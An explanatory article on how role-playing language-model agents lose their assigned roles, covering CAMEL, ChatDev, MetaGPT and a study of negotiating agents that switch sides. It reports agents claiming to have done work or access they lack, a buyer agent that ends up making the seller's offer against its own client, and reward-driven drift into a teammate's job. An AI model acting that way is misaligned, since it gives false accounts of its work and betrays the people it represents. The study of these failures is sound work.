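# Role flipping and persona drift in role-playing language-model agents

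## What is an assigned role, and in what ways can an agent lose it?

A role-playing language-model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that a developer has instructed to play a role, such as a customer, a software tester, or a manager who hands out work. Developers have two or more of these agents talk to each other to divide up a job, negotiate for different people, or produce conversations for training other models. Software called a role-playing framework passes messages between the agents and gives each one a different role prompt, a text that names its role and lists its duties. Agents often depart from their roles. Some start giving orders when they were supposed to take them, some slip out of character, and some keep thanking one another until they reach the message limit.

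In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over hotel rooms. Each agent's role prompt states its identity ("You are a hotel agent"), lists its objectives and gives it a private scoring rule for the deal. The hotel agent also has a software tool for recording a booking, which the customer agent lacks. This part of the role exists outside the conversation, so nothing the customer agent writes can change it. The rest of the role is text that the model reads along with everything else in the conversation, and only the model's training keeps it following the role prompt forty messages later.

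### Messages and their labels

Each time a chat model replies, the software sends it the whole conversation so far as a list of messages, each with some content and a label for its source. Programmers also call this label a "role", but it is different from the part that an agent plays. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for such lists, gives every chat message exactly one of four labels. "System" marks standing instructions, including any persona. "User" marks input from outside, "assistant" marks what the model itself wrote earlier, and "tool" marks results from other programs.

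In an example from OpenAI's guide for programmers, the programmer sends a message labeled "user" asking for a joke, and the model returns a message labeled "assistant" with the joke's first line. To continue, the programmer sends both messages back with a new "user" message at the end. In this simple setup, the model receives only this list of messages, so the labels are its only record of who wrote what.

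The labels also affect how the model treats the text. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI trains them on conversations in this format, where a model "is only designed to play one participant", the assistant. In the October 2025 version, the labels also determine authority, so a developer's instructions outrank a user's, and text labeled "assistant" or "tool" has no authority of its own.

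### Two models in a loop

Suppose that a framework links two models to plan a wedding lunch for sixty guests. One plays a caterer, who gives the instructions. The other plays a cook, who carries them out in writing, with recipes and shopping lists. In the usual terms the caterer is the AI user and the cook is the AI assistant. Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *CAMEL*, wrote this loop down as two steps:

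Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

The AI user reads the record so far and writes an instruction. The AI assistant reads the same record plus the new instruction and writes a solution. The framework adds both to the record and repeats the process until the AI user declares the task done or the conversation reaches a limit.

In the formulas, both agents read a single record, but the software must keep two, one for each agent, with the same words under opposite labels. In the message lists in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024), each agent's own replies carry the "assistant" label and its partner's carry the "user" label. In the code reference of CAMEL-AI, the organisation that maintains the CAMEL framework, incoming messages also take the "user" label, to mark them as external.

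So the caterer is the user in the story but the assistant in the chat format. In its own record, every instruction it has given is labeled as an assistant message, and every recipe from the cook as a user message. Under a ranking like OpenAI's, this reverses the intended chain of command. If the cook writes "Now send me the seating plan", the caterer receives this as a user's request. Only the role prompt, which ranks higher, gives it a reason not to obey.

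*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) considers three ways to link two models, looking for one that works with models from many companies. The simplest is to treat the partner as a user, but developers train models to please users, which can make an agent too agreeable toward another agent. Some companies' interfaces also refuse a conversation that opens with an "assistant" message, so an agent that has to speak first, like the caterer, needs an invented "user" message to reply to. The second method puts the whole dialogue into a single "user" message as a script and asks the model for the next line. This makes the model less likely to be too agreeable, but the format is probably less familiar from training. The paper uses the third method, in which a system message explains that the user is only a go-between and a prefix marks each message from the other agent.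 With all three methods, the model's reply is still an "assistant" message.

Labelling a model's lines "assistant" may hinder it less than expected when it plays another role. A user simulator is a language model that plays the human user so that developers can test or train an assistant. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that models kept to the user's part better when their own lines were labelled "assistant" rather than "user". Google's Gemma 3 was an exception and did well with its lines labelled "user". Presumably most chat models write best under the label they learned to write under, even when they play someone else.

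### One dialogue, spoiled in several ways

When the lunch planning goes well, the caterer writes "Make the shopping list for the mushroom soup", and the cook answers with a list that includes nine kilograms of mushrooms and twelve litres of stock. Then the caterer moves on to the next dish.

If the cook delivers the shopping list and adds, "Next, draw up the seating plan and tell me when you have finished," and the caterer does so, the two have flipped roles. The AI assistant (the cook) has started giving instructions, and the AI user (the caterer) has started following them. The term "role flipping" also covers a change by only one agent, such as when the caterer writes the shopping list itself and never asks the cook for it.

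When a cook agent answers "Make the shopping list for the mushroom soup" with the same words, it has produced a repeated instruction. Li and colleagues count this separately from role flipping, even though it can look like an order to the caterer, because the agents have not changed places. The cook has repeated the last message without doing any work or giving the caterer a new task.

In a flake reply, the agent promises to do the work instead of doing it, as in "I will put the list together right away." This would be a good answer from a human cook, who would then write the list. But a language model does nothing between messages unless the framework calls it again, so if it has not included the list in its reply or produced it with a tool along the way, the list does not exist.

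In a courtesy loop, the agents keep exchanging pleasantries after they have finished planning. The caterer thanks the cook, the cook wishes the couple a lovely day, and the two go on trading good wishes and goodbyes. The loop continues because the framework keeps prompting each model for another message, and models tend to answer a polite message with another polite message. Li and colleagues described all four failures, under these or similar names, from their early work with CAMEL.

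Persona drift is the gradual loss of an assigned character, viewpoint or style. Suppose the caterer's role prompt describes someone brusque, with twenty years in the trade, who despises cream and never writes more than two sentences. Forty messages later, the caterer is writing courteous paragraphs with headings and suggesting a splash of cream. The division of labour has not changed, since the caterer still gives the instructions and the cook still follows them.

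Role overstepping can happen only in a team whose agents have separate jobs. Suppose a third agent, a buyer, is responsible for pricing the ingredients and choosing the suppliers. The caterer asks the cook for a shopping list, and the cook includes prices and recommends a wholesaler. Even if the prices are right, the buyer now has nothing to do, or repeats the work and arrives at different figures. Some papers call this role drift, which is easy to confuse with persona drift, although the cook may still be in character.

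Shekkizhar and colleagues define echoing as a failure in which an agent abandons its identity and produces language or decisions that fit its partner's. It arises between agents that each have their own interests to represent. In one of their examples, a customer agent that is booking a room asks the hotel whether there is anything else it can assist with. The same could happen at the lunch if the caterer acted for the couple, who want to spend little, and the cook for a restaurant that wants to sell its most expensive menu. The caterer would be echoing if it told the restaurant, "We can offer you the truffle menu at 55 euros a head, shall I reserve it for you?" It would not be echoing if it opened at 30 euros and settled at 39. Shekkizhar and colleagues told their human reviewers not to count agreement or compromise as a loss of identity, since otherwise any successful negotiation could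 be mistaken for echoing.

All of these failures can happen in a single conversation, without any change to the models. Training-induced role drift builds up over many conversations, while developers are still training the models. Suppose they reward the caterer and the cook jointly whenever the final menu is good. The caterer may learn to write the complete recipe into its "instruction", so that the cook only has to copy it. The team's score rises even though the caterer no longer does the job its role prompt describes.

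### Where the agent goes, and what it loses

The failures differ in the direction the agent moves and in what it loses. An agent can lose its manner (its voice, character and style) or its function (what it decides, what it produces and whose interests it serves).

| Failure | Where the agent moves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Role flipping | Toward its partner | Function |
| Echoing | Toward its partner | Manner, function or both |
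| Persona drift | Often toward the model's default assistant manner | Manner |
| Role overstepping | Toward a teammate's job | The limits of its function |
| Repeated instruction | Into repetition | Function |
| Courtesy loop | Into repetition | Function |
| Flake reply | Nowhere; it keeps its place and leaves the work undone | Function |
| Training-induced role drift | Wherever the reward leads, for example into a teammate's job | Function |

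The first two directions are hard to tell apart when an AI plays the user. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that models with the usual chat training default to the assistant's role even when instructed to play a user. The paper describes this default as helpful, cooperative and intent on finishing the task, with longer, more formal and more explanatory messages than real people write. The caterer's partner, the cook, is also an assistant, so a caterer that starts writing recipes may be imitating the cook or falling back on what it would do with no role prompt, and the transcript looks the same either way. A cook that starts giving orders is a clearer case, because it is moving toward its partner and away from the default. The hotel customer that offers its assistance to the hotel is ambiguous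 in the same way as the caterer. The cause matters for the remedy, since hiding the partner's style from an agent would do little against a habit the agent already had.

Losing a role's manner is easier to notice than losing its function, and often less serious. A customer agent that writes "thank you for choosing our hotel" but then books the cheapest suitable room has still served the customer. One that always sounds like a customer but steers toward the room that earns the hotel the most has failed the person it represents, and a reader who checks only the wording will miss this. Decisions are harder to judge than wording, because a bad deal may come from echoing or just from weak bargaining.

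Manner matters more for user simulators than for other role-playing agents, because a simulator that stops behaving like a person no longer does its job. Real users get confused, lose trust and give up. Jeong and colleagues point out that when a simulator patiently continues to the end, the assistant under test gets credit for successes it would not have had with people.

For these reasons, researchers need to measure role fidelity, the degree to which an agent's behaviour matches its assigned role, separately from task success. If the caterer writes every recipe itself, the lunch may be excellent, but its role fidelity would be close to zero. A cook can also stay in its role and still make a bad soup.

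### Roles in a tree of questions

The caterer and cook form a chain of two, whereas a decomposition hierarchy is a tree. An agent at the top splits a question into sub-questions, and agents further down answer these or split them again. Each answer goes back to the agent that asked, which combines it with the others. The best-known version is HCH, a thought experiment that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. The name is a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". A man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Asked what a caterer should charge per head, Hugh might have one copy work out the cost of the ingredients and another the hours in the kitchen, and the first copy might ask a third about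 the price of mushrooms. Christiano offered HCH as a precise way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment". Nobody can build HCH as stated, but a buildable version would replace the perfect copies with a model's prediction of what the person would say, and would have to stop splitting at some depth.

HCH involves splitting questions, answering them, and combining the answers. Hugh and his copies do all three as they see fit, so a copy that happens to know the price of mushrooms can give it without breaking a rule. An agent has a role to lose only when a developer divides these jobs among language models, making one the decomposer, which splits the question, and others the solvers, which answer the parts. The decomposer can then overstep its role by answering the question itself. This is an easy mistake because the question reaches it as a "user" message, which chat models ordinarily answer.

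## What went wrong in the first role-playing frameworks?

Much of the vocabulary for describing how agents lose their roles comes from CAMEL, a 2023 framework in which Li and colleagues linked an AI user and an AI assistant. They wanted to know whether a second model could replace the person who normally steers a chatbot through a long task, with a human supplying only an idea and two job titles. Both agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Current models are far stronger, so failure rates from this period are a poor guide to how often they fail. The designs have stayed relevant longer, because later frameworks either borrowed CAMEL's prompts or reacted against them.

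### From an idea to 25,000 conversations

In the paper's main example, a human wants a trading bot for the stock market and assigns the roles of stock trader to the AI user and Python programmer to the AI assistant. Before the two start talking, a third agent, the task specifier, turns the idea into a concrete task. In this case, the task is to build a bot that reads social media comments about a stock, judges whether they are positive or negative, and trades on the result. Li and colleagues added the specifier because someone who knows little about a field would struggle to write such a task. They prompted it to be creative and imaginative, but not to check whether two agents that can only write text could do the job.

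The framework then gives each agent its role prompt, and the loop of instruction and solution begins. After step t, the record is a set of pairs, each with an instruction I and a solution S:

Mₜ = {(I₀, S₀), ..., (Iₜ, Sₜ)}

This notation treats everything the AI user writes as an instruction and everything the AI assistant writes as a solution. If the caterer, as the AI user, wrote a recipe, it would be recorded as an instruction. In the method Li and colleagues call inception prompting, developers write prompts only for the start of the conversation. After that, each agent's message serves as the other's prompt.

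The 25,000 conversations in the AI Society dataset are based on roles and tasks that the model itself generated: 50 roles for the assistant, 50 for the user, and 10 tasks for every pairing. Nobody checked whether the pairings made sense, so in some of them an actor has to help an accountant prepare financial statements.

### Four failures in transcript

The paper's appendix gives an example of each failure. In the role-flipping example, the AI user asks for access to a shared folder of translated documents. The assistant, which cannot open or share a folder, answers under the heading "Instruction:", says it has received access, and asks for the first document. The AI user then apologises that, as an AI language model, it cannot see the documents, and offers advice on grammar and punctuation if the assistant names the second document. The assistant responds with another instruction. The agents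 have now swapped roles, and the AI user has also stopped pretending to have an occupation.

In the example of a repeated instruction, the assistant is told to design an exercise that helps actors take direction. It says that it has one, then copies out the instruction. In the example of a flake reply, the AI user asks for a script that generates all possible input combinations for an application, and the assistant replies only that it will write one.

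The courtesy loop is the oddest of the four. After a long run of goodbyes, the assistant remarks that the two agents seem to be stuck in a loop. It then asks whether it can help with anything else, the AI user thanks it, and the goodbyes start again. Noticing the loop does not end it, because both agents can only write more messages.

### The role prompts and the stop rules

Li and colleagues wrote each agent's prompt as if its partner were speaking. In the assistant's prompt, "I" is the AI user and "you" is the assistant. The AI user's prompt reverses this. The prompt lines below are the ones whose purpose they explain.

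| Line in the role prompt | Who receives it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Never forget you are a" (own role) "and I am a" (partner's role) | Both | Assigns the role and identifies the partner |
| "Never flip roles!" | Both | Prevents role flipping |
| "Never instruct me!" | AI assistant | Prevents role flipping |
| Decline honestly if an instruction is impossible, illegal or immoral, and explain why | AI assistant | Prevents harmful or false answers |
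| Always start with "Solution:" and be specific | AI assistant | Keeps the format and prevents flake replies |
| Always end with "Next request." | AI assistant | Keeps the conversation going |
| Write only an "Instruction:" and an "Input:" | AI user | Produces pairs that can serve as training data |
| When the task is done, reply only with a fixed code word | AI user | Prevents courtesy loops |

Other lines restate the task for both agents and require the AI user to give instructions, not ask questions. The researchers also warn that questions from the assistant can contribute to role flipping, presumably because they invite the AI user to answer. No line forbids the assistant from repeating an instruction, though the closest is a requirement to give a "specific solution". A stricter version for programming tasks bans questions from the assistant and explicitly bans flake solutions. It also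 requires the simple present tense, which rules out "I will".

The framework ends a conversation when the AI user has given no instruction for three rounds, when the assistant gives an instruction, when the AI user sends the code word, when either agent reaches the model's limit on text length, or after 40 messages. The 40-message limit is partly meant to control cost. The model rereads the whole record for every reply, so the cost grows with the square of the length, and a conversation of 40 messages costs about four times as much as one of 20.

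Under these rules, the conversation ends as soon as the assistant gives an instruction, but an AI user that stops giving instructions has three rounds to recover. The framework doesn't correct the agent in either case.

### Did the prompts work?

The main text of the paper gives no rate for any of the four failures, but the appendix charts how the conversations ended. In the AI Society dataset, the most common reason was that the assistant had given an instruction. Five rules could end a conversation, so this one must account for at least a fifth of the endings, or a sixth if the chart counts the two agents' length limits separately. So the assistant kept reversing the roles even though its prompt said "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" In the programming dataset, most conversations reached the length limit first, because code takes up a lot of room.

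The appendix also compares the original prompt with two variations. One drops the assistant's answer format (the "Solution:" opening and the "Next request." ending). The other keeps the format and adds a task planner, an agent that divides the task into subtasks in advance and shows the list to both partners. With either change, considerably more conversations ended with the code word and fewer ended because the assistant gave an instruction, but flake replies became significantly more common.

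The answer format therefore seems to reduce flake replies but increase role flipping, possibly because "Next request." makes the assistant ask for something in every message, which is close to giving an instruction. The planner may help because both agents can see what comes next, so the assistant has less reason to propose it. Both variations keep "Never flip roles!", so the comparison doesn't test whether the line aimed most directly at flipping has any effect.

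CAMEL's prompt has barely changed since 2023. CAMEL-AI's current documentation lists the same lines and advertises "zero-role-flip" collaboration, but also advises users to watch for infinite loops. In a tutorial, CAMEL-AI claims that its agents overcome role flipping, repeated instructions, flake replies and endless loops. Neither source includes measurements, and the 2023 charts for gpt-3.5-turbo contradict the "zero-role-flip" claim.

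Human voters still preferred the agents' solutions to a single reply from gpt-3.5-turbo. For each of 100 AI Society tasks, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 condense the agents' conversation into one solution, which voters compared with the single reply. Of 453 votes, 76.3% favored the agents, 10.4% favored the single reply, and the rest were undecided. Part of that margin may be due to GPT-4, a stronger model, having written the agents' final solutions. The vote also measured only task success, so it doesn't show how well the agents kept to their roles.

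### How other frameworks responded

Several groups built on CAMEL within months. In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) simulated a software company whose agents include a chief executive, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. They list role flipping, repeated instructions and "fake replies" among the problems that arise when agents simply exchange messages, and adopted inception prompting to address them.

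ChatDev also keeps its conversations short. It divides a project into five subtasks and gives each to a pair of agents, one instructing and one assisting, with new role prompts at the start. Only the finished solutions carry over to the next subtask, so the pair working on the tests does not read the designers' whole conversation. A pair stops after ten rounds, or earlier if two revisions leave the code unchanged. The second condition depends on the code rather than the wording of a message, so it would soon stop two agents that were only thanking each other.

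ChatDev takes the opposite approach to CAMEL by requiring the assistant to ask questions. Qian and colleagues blame much of the faulty code on vague instructions, so during code completion, review and testing the assistant has to ask for details, such as the exact name of a software library, before it answers. They call this a deliberate "role reversal". The instructor supplies the details, and then the assistant does the work. Without this step, their overall quality score fell from 0.40 to 0.31. The score is the product of the share of programs without unfinished parts, the share that run, and a measure of how well the code fits the request. So an assistant's question isn't necessarily a failure, at least when the framework expects it and the agents return to their original roles afterwards.

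Removing the roles from the prompts lowered the score more, to 0.22. A programmer agent whose role mentioned a preference for graphical interfaces built them, while one without a role wrote programs that run only from a command line. These results are good evidence that a role prompt affects what an agent produces, but they do not measure how faithfully the agents kept to their roles. Later work counted how often ChatDev's agents did one another's jobs.

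Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, went further and removed most of the conversation. They cite repeated instructions and endless message loops as reasons for their design, and mock the small talk of role-playing agents with an invented product manager and architect who ask each other about lunch. MetaGPT's agents are a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality tester. They work in a fixed order and hand over documents in set formats. The architect, for example, delivers an interface design and a diagram of how the parts interact. All documents go into a shared pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds it needs and acts only when everything it depends on has arrived.

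In CAMEL every message triggers a reply, but an architect in MetaGPT that has received no new requirements has nothing to respond to, which removes one of the conditions for a courtesy loop. Role flipping should also be harder, since an engineer that wrote a requirements document would be using another role's format. Both points are inferences from MetaGPT's design, because Hong and colleagues, like Qian and colleagues, did not count role failures.

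The MetaGPT and ChatDev papers instead evaluated the software their agents produced, and each reported better results for its own system. In the MetaGPT paper, human raters scored how well the programs ran on a scale from 1 to 4, and MetaGPT received 3.75 against ChatDev's 2.25 on seven tasks. In the ChatDev paper, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's.

Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023) used CAMEL unchanged in a third project, *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*. They gave CAMEL's prompts to gpt-3.5-turbo agents and asked for simple dice games, with a limit of 50 messages. The agents produced working games, and a task specifier led to a more elaborate one with a welcome screen and two dice. Zhuge and colleagues conclude that the agents can collaborate according to their roles, but they support this with examples and give no failure counts.

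One of their exchanges shows why such counts are hard to automate. Asked to create a window for the game, the game developer begins "I will use", which looks like a flake reply, but then supplies the code. The Python programmer also gives the orders, while the game developer writes the Python. This looks like a role flip, but the framework may have made the programmer the AI user, so a reader has to know which agent received which prompt before calling it a failure.

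### A later count of role flips

In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) counted flips in the AI Society conversations by searching the text for the labels that CAMEL requires. A message counts as flipped if the AI user's contains only "Solution:" or the assistant's contains only "Instruction:". A message with both labels counts as normal, and one with neither counts as an interruption. Many interruptions were apologies or empty praise.

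The method is practical for 25,000 conversations, but it checks labels, not behaviour. In the example with the shared folder, the AI user's offer to correct the grammar carries no label, so the method would count it as an interruption. It would count the assistant that copied the acting instruction as flipped, although Li and colleagues treat that as a separate failure.

Das and colleagues found flips in 2.94% of conversations, which would be about 735 in the whole dataset, and the AI user made every one of them. This seems to conflict with the earlier charts, in which an instruction from the assistant was the most common reason for a conversation to end. The stop rules probably explain the difference. CAMEL ended the conversation as soon as the assistant gave an instruction, and if it did not save that last message, a later search would miss it. The AI user's flips remained in the data because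 CAMEL allowed that agent three rounds before ending the conversation. If this is right, the 2.94% covers only the flips that did not immediately end a conversation, and the full rate was several times higher.

The best example is a conversation in which an actor assists an accountant. The accountant, as AI user, tells the actor to retrieve three months of bank statements, then the credit card statements, and then to enter the expenses into accounting software. Each time the actor answers "Solution: I will" and promises work it cannot do. All three answers are flake replies, which the format was supposed to prevent. In the seventh message the accountant apologises for an unspecified error and asks the actor to repeat the last instruction. The actor repeats it. The accountant then takes the assistant's role, writing "Solution:" and promising to enter the expenses itself, and the actor replies,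 "Next request, please."

The accountant's flipped message repeats the actor's earlier promise word for word, then adds a request. In a second transcript, a social media manager asks a zoologist to suggest guest speakers, receives three names, and sends the same list back as its own solution. The zoologist continues with the next part of the task, and the manager's next message gives instructions again. In both transcripts, the AI user takes over the assistant's role by copying its text. Two examples prove little, but they suggest that some flips are a form of repetition, in which the model continues a pattern from earlier in the conversation.

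Das and colleagues suspect that interruptions trigger flips. Interruptions occur in 26.12% of conversations, and 8.22% of those also contain a flip. These figures and the overall rate imply that only about 1.1% of conversations without an interruption contain a flip. In conversations with both, the interruption came first 88.8% of the time. The accountant fits this pattern, but the social media manager does not. The link is suggestive, but longer conversations have more room for both events. Interruptions are also much more common than flips, so the first interruption would often come before the first flip by chance.

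Flip rates also differed up to tenfold depending on the AI user's occupation, for instance between web developers and accountants. Das and colleagues found that average conversation length did not explain the gap. They attribute it to the model's trouble with particular occupations, but this does little more than restate the finding. Chance explains some of the gap, but a tenfold difference is too large for chance alone. Each occupation appears in 500 conversations, which at the overall rate would produce about 15 flips. Even if all 50 occupations were equally prone to flipping, the highest and lowest counts would typically differ three- or fourfold. Perhaps an AI user flips more readily when the task belongs to its own occupation, as when an accountant has to instruct an actor to do bookkeeping, but the study did not test this.

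### Do long conversations cause flipping?

Conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole dataset, and flips rarely occurred in the first six messages. Das and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has trouble staying in its role as a conversation goes on. That may be true, but the difference in averages is weak evidence for it.

Suppose that every message carries the same small chance of a flip, from the first to the last. A conversation of 30 messages then has about three times the chance of one with 10, simply because it offers more opportunities. Long conversations will be overrepresented among the flipped ones even though the model never gets any worse at keeping its role. If μ is the average length of all conversations and σ is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the lengths vary), then:

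average length of flipped conversations = μ + σ²/μ

With μ = 14.4, flipped conversations would average 20.1 messages if σ² were 5.7 × 14.4, or about 82, which makes σ about 9 messages. Das and colleagues plot the distribution of lengths but report only the averages as numbers, so σ has to be judged by comparison with simple distributions. If lengths were spread evenly between 2 and 27 messages, σ would be about 7 and flipped conversations would average 18. If every exchange had the same chance of being the last, σ would be about 13 and they would average 27, ignoring the limit of 40. The reported 20.1 lies between these two averages, so a constant chance of flipping per message could easily produce the whole difference between 14.4 and 20.1.

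The rarity of flips in the first six messages is better evidence that the chance of a flip rises after the beginning of a conversation. If the chance were the same for every message, as many as 42% of flips would fall within those six messages, since six is 42% of the average conversation length. The share would still be about a third without the AI user's opening message, which should probably not count because there is no solution yet for it to copy and it has just been prompted to start instructing.

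But the chance of a flip need not keep rising. If flips are impossible in the first six messages and equally likely in every message after that, and nearly all conversations last at least six messages, the formula becomes μ + σ²/(μ − 6). A standard deviation of about 7 is then enough to give 20.1. The two findings therefore fit a model that can't flip in the first few exchanges and is then as likely to flip at message 12 as at message 30, but they also fit one that drifts steadily from its role.

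Flips could also affect conversation length directly. The accountant and the actor spent four messages on an apology, a repetition, a copied promise and an empty reply, none of which advanced the task. Flips like this make a conversation longer, which may explain some of the difference. Flips can also shorten a conversation, because a stop rule ends it if the AI user stays flipped for three rounds.

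The comparison group is also flawed because its average of 14.4 includes all the conversations that CAMEL stopped early when the assistant gave an instruction. Those conversations also contained a flip, but they count as unflipped if the last message is missing. Stopping them early lowers the average, which makes the flipped conversations look long by comparison. A fairer test would calculate, for each message number, the share of conversations still running and not yet flipped that flipped at that point. Das and colleagues plot where the first flips occurred, but they don't divide by the number of conversations that got that far, so the plot cannot show whether the risk grows or stays constant.

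## How often do agents representing opposite parties take each other's side?

CAMEL's two agents work toward the same result, so a flipped role mostly wastes messages. But when agents bargain for different people, an agent that takes the other side may give away money belonging to the person it represents. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce measured how often agents switch sides in more than 2,500 conversations between models released in 2024 and 2025.

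### Private goals, shared messages

Three of the four settings are sales: a hotel room, a car, and supplies for a company. The fourth is a medical checkup. In the sales settings, a customer agent talks to a seller agent. Each agent sees the other's messages but not its tools, reasoning or scoring rule. The conversation stops when either agent ends it or when both have had 12 turns.

In one version of the hotel setting, the customer agent's goal is to book one night with a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150. It gains a point for every dollar below that limit and loses one for every dollar above it. It also earns five points for each required amenity and three for each optional one, such as breakfast. The hotel agent gets ten points for making a booking, a tenth of a point per dollar of profit, and one point per extra amenity. The two agents have opposing goals on price, but some deals,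 such as a late checkout for two extra dollars, can raise both scores.

The researchers tested 22 versions of the customer agent, some of which used the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. They paired each version with three sellers, run on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 66 configurations.

The most complete reversal they print comes from the supply setting. The customer agent, OpenAI's o3 at its highest reasoning effort, was supposed to buy lithium-ion cells. The supplier agent said its catalog had no details on them and offered general guidance instead. The customer agent then replied, "Great news—we can meet your requirements", and formally proposed to supply 100,000 cells at $3.20 each within 25 days.

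Other examples are less damaging. A car dealer's agent asks $35,500 for a Toyota and another $500 for a backup camera. The customer agent answers like a salesman, offering to "include the backup camera for you" and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer agrees. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe this as a customer making concessions on the dealership's behalf, but the customer saved $1,000. In a hotel example, the customer agent books a room for $140 and receives a confirmation, then repeats it as if it were the hotel, welcoming "Mr. Smith". The booking was already settled, so the switch did not affect its terms. All three examples count equally as echoing, though only the battery buyer clearly stopped doing its job.

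### Who decides what counts as echoing

GPT-4o judged each completed conversation and reported whether either agent had echoed, which one, and in which message. Its instructions describe both roles and list telltale phrases, such as a customer saying "We look forward to welcoming you". With this list, the judge will mostly catch changes in how an agent speaks.

Human reviewers classified conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it in 91.1% of cases. They read 150 conversations, but the published percentages are consistent with a comparison of 90, half of which the judge had flagged. In that case, the reviewers rejected 6 of the 45 flags and found echoing in 2 of the 45 conversations the judge had passed. If the judge made errors at those rates for every model, a measured rate of 70% would mean a true rate of about 62%, and a measured 5% would mean about 9%. The second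 correction is rough because it rests on two missed cases, but the two corrections suggest that the judge somewhat exaggerates the gap between the best and worst models.

The choice of judge matters more. On a sample where GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations, three other models found it in 38% to 46%. Shekkizhar and colleagues think this may mean their rates are too low, but the human labels are evidence against that. Reviewers found echoing in about 4% of the conversations where GPT-4o had found none, whereas GPT-4.1, the strictest judge, must have flagged at least a quarter of them. The stricter judges were probably counting things that people would not. Either way, the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

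### Which models echo

The study's headline range is 5% to 70%, depending on the model and setting, though some results for individual settings fall slightly below or above it.

| Customer agent | Echoing in the three sales settings | Echoing in the medical setting | Average turn of the first echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 15–18% (range for Gemini 2.5) | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Varies by about 43 points | 15–18% (range for Gemini 2.5) | 8.9 |
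| Claude Sonnet 4 | Varies by about 43 points | None | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | None | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | None | About 3 to 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% | About 3 to 4 |

The setting made a large difference for some models. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply negotiations. The roughly 2,000 sales conversations were spread over 20 customer versions and three settings, so each percentage is based on about 33 conversations, and the 58% has a margin of error of around 17 points. The gap between cars and supplies is therefore real, but the gap between hotels and supplies could be due to chance.

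The results only weakly support the idea that the problem will disappear as models get stronger. GPT-5 had the lowest average rate, but GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason before it answers, did nearly as well. o3, which reasons far more before answering, wrote the battery proposal. GPT-4o echoed several times as often as GPT-4.1, though both come from the same company. How each model was trained seems to matter more than its general ability, but the study did not examine the models' internals, so it doesn't show which aspect of training is responsible. Weakness may still play some part, since the small Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate in the medical setting, at 30%.

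Reasoning did little to prevent echoing. Customer agents that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for those that did not. The rate was nearly the same at low (32.7%), medium (32.8%) and high (32.9%) reasoning effort. The five-point gap is hard to interpret because the two groups contain different models, and one extreme model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, can shift a group's average considerably. Comparing the same models with and without reasoning is fairer, and echoing remained substantial in that comparison too.

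The models' written reasoning gives some idea of why they switch sides. It rarely includes a check such as whether a customer would say this. In one supply negotiation, o3 described itself as "a customer agent" in its reasoning and then drafted a supplier's offer. One of Gemini 2.5 Pro's customer agents planned to report its booking details "back to the user", although only the hotel would read its messages. The chat format labels a partner's messages "user", so the agent may have mistaken the hotel for its client. Such traces are weak evidence, though, and Shekkizhar and colleagues themselves think that many of them justify a reply the model would have written anyway.

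### Are customers more prone to it than sellers?

In all three sales settings, the customer agent did most of the echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that chat training is the cause, since it trains models to serve customers far more often than to act as customers.

However, the study's design favours the sellers. The researchers chose three seller models partly because they echoed little, while the customers included every version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A fair comparison would compare each model's echoing rate as a customer with its rate as a seller, using the three models that played both parts, but the study does not report this. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales as a customer, yet the researchers still considered it a low-echoing seller. So the part an agent plays probably does affect how often it echoes, though the charts may overstate the effect.

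In the medical setting, one agent also plays the person being served, yet most models never echoed there. When Gemini 2.5 Flash did, its patient agent began interpreting its own blood sugar readings for the doctor, remarking that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like". The researchers attribute the low rates to the doctor's authority, which they say keeps the two roles apart. This is plausible but untested, because a checkup also differs from a sale in that it involves no price, its participants do not compete, and a well-informed patient can legitimately sound a little like a doctor, which makes echoing harder to recognise.

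### Late in the conversation, or close to the deal?

Shekkizhar and colleagues found that echoing becomes more likely as a conversation goes on, with the first echo coming at turn 7.6 on average. They suggest that the model's attention to its role prompt may be fading. Conversations with echoing were slightly longer than those without, at 9.6 turns against 8.7.

Another possible explanation for these numbers is that closing the deal prompts the echo. If echoing conversations last 9.6 turns on average and the first echo comes at turn 7.6, it typically arrives about two turns before the end, when the parties confirm the booking and say goodbye. A hotel's agent uses confirmations and offers of further help, and the judge looks for those phrases. The hotel customer that welcomed Mr. Smith did so only after the deal was done. A model that echoed only when it had something to confirm would produce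 the same average onset, however well it retained its role prompt. Researchers could test this by lengthening the bargaining without changing how it ends and checking whether the first echo stays close to the deal or stays near turn 8.

### Completed deals hide the failure

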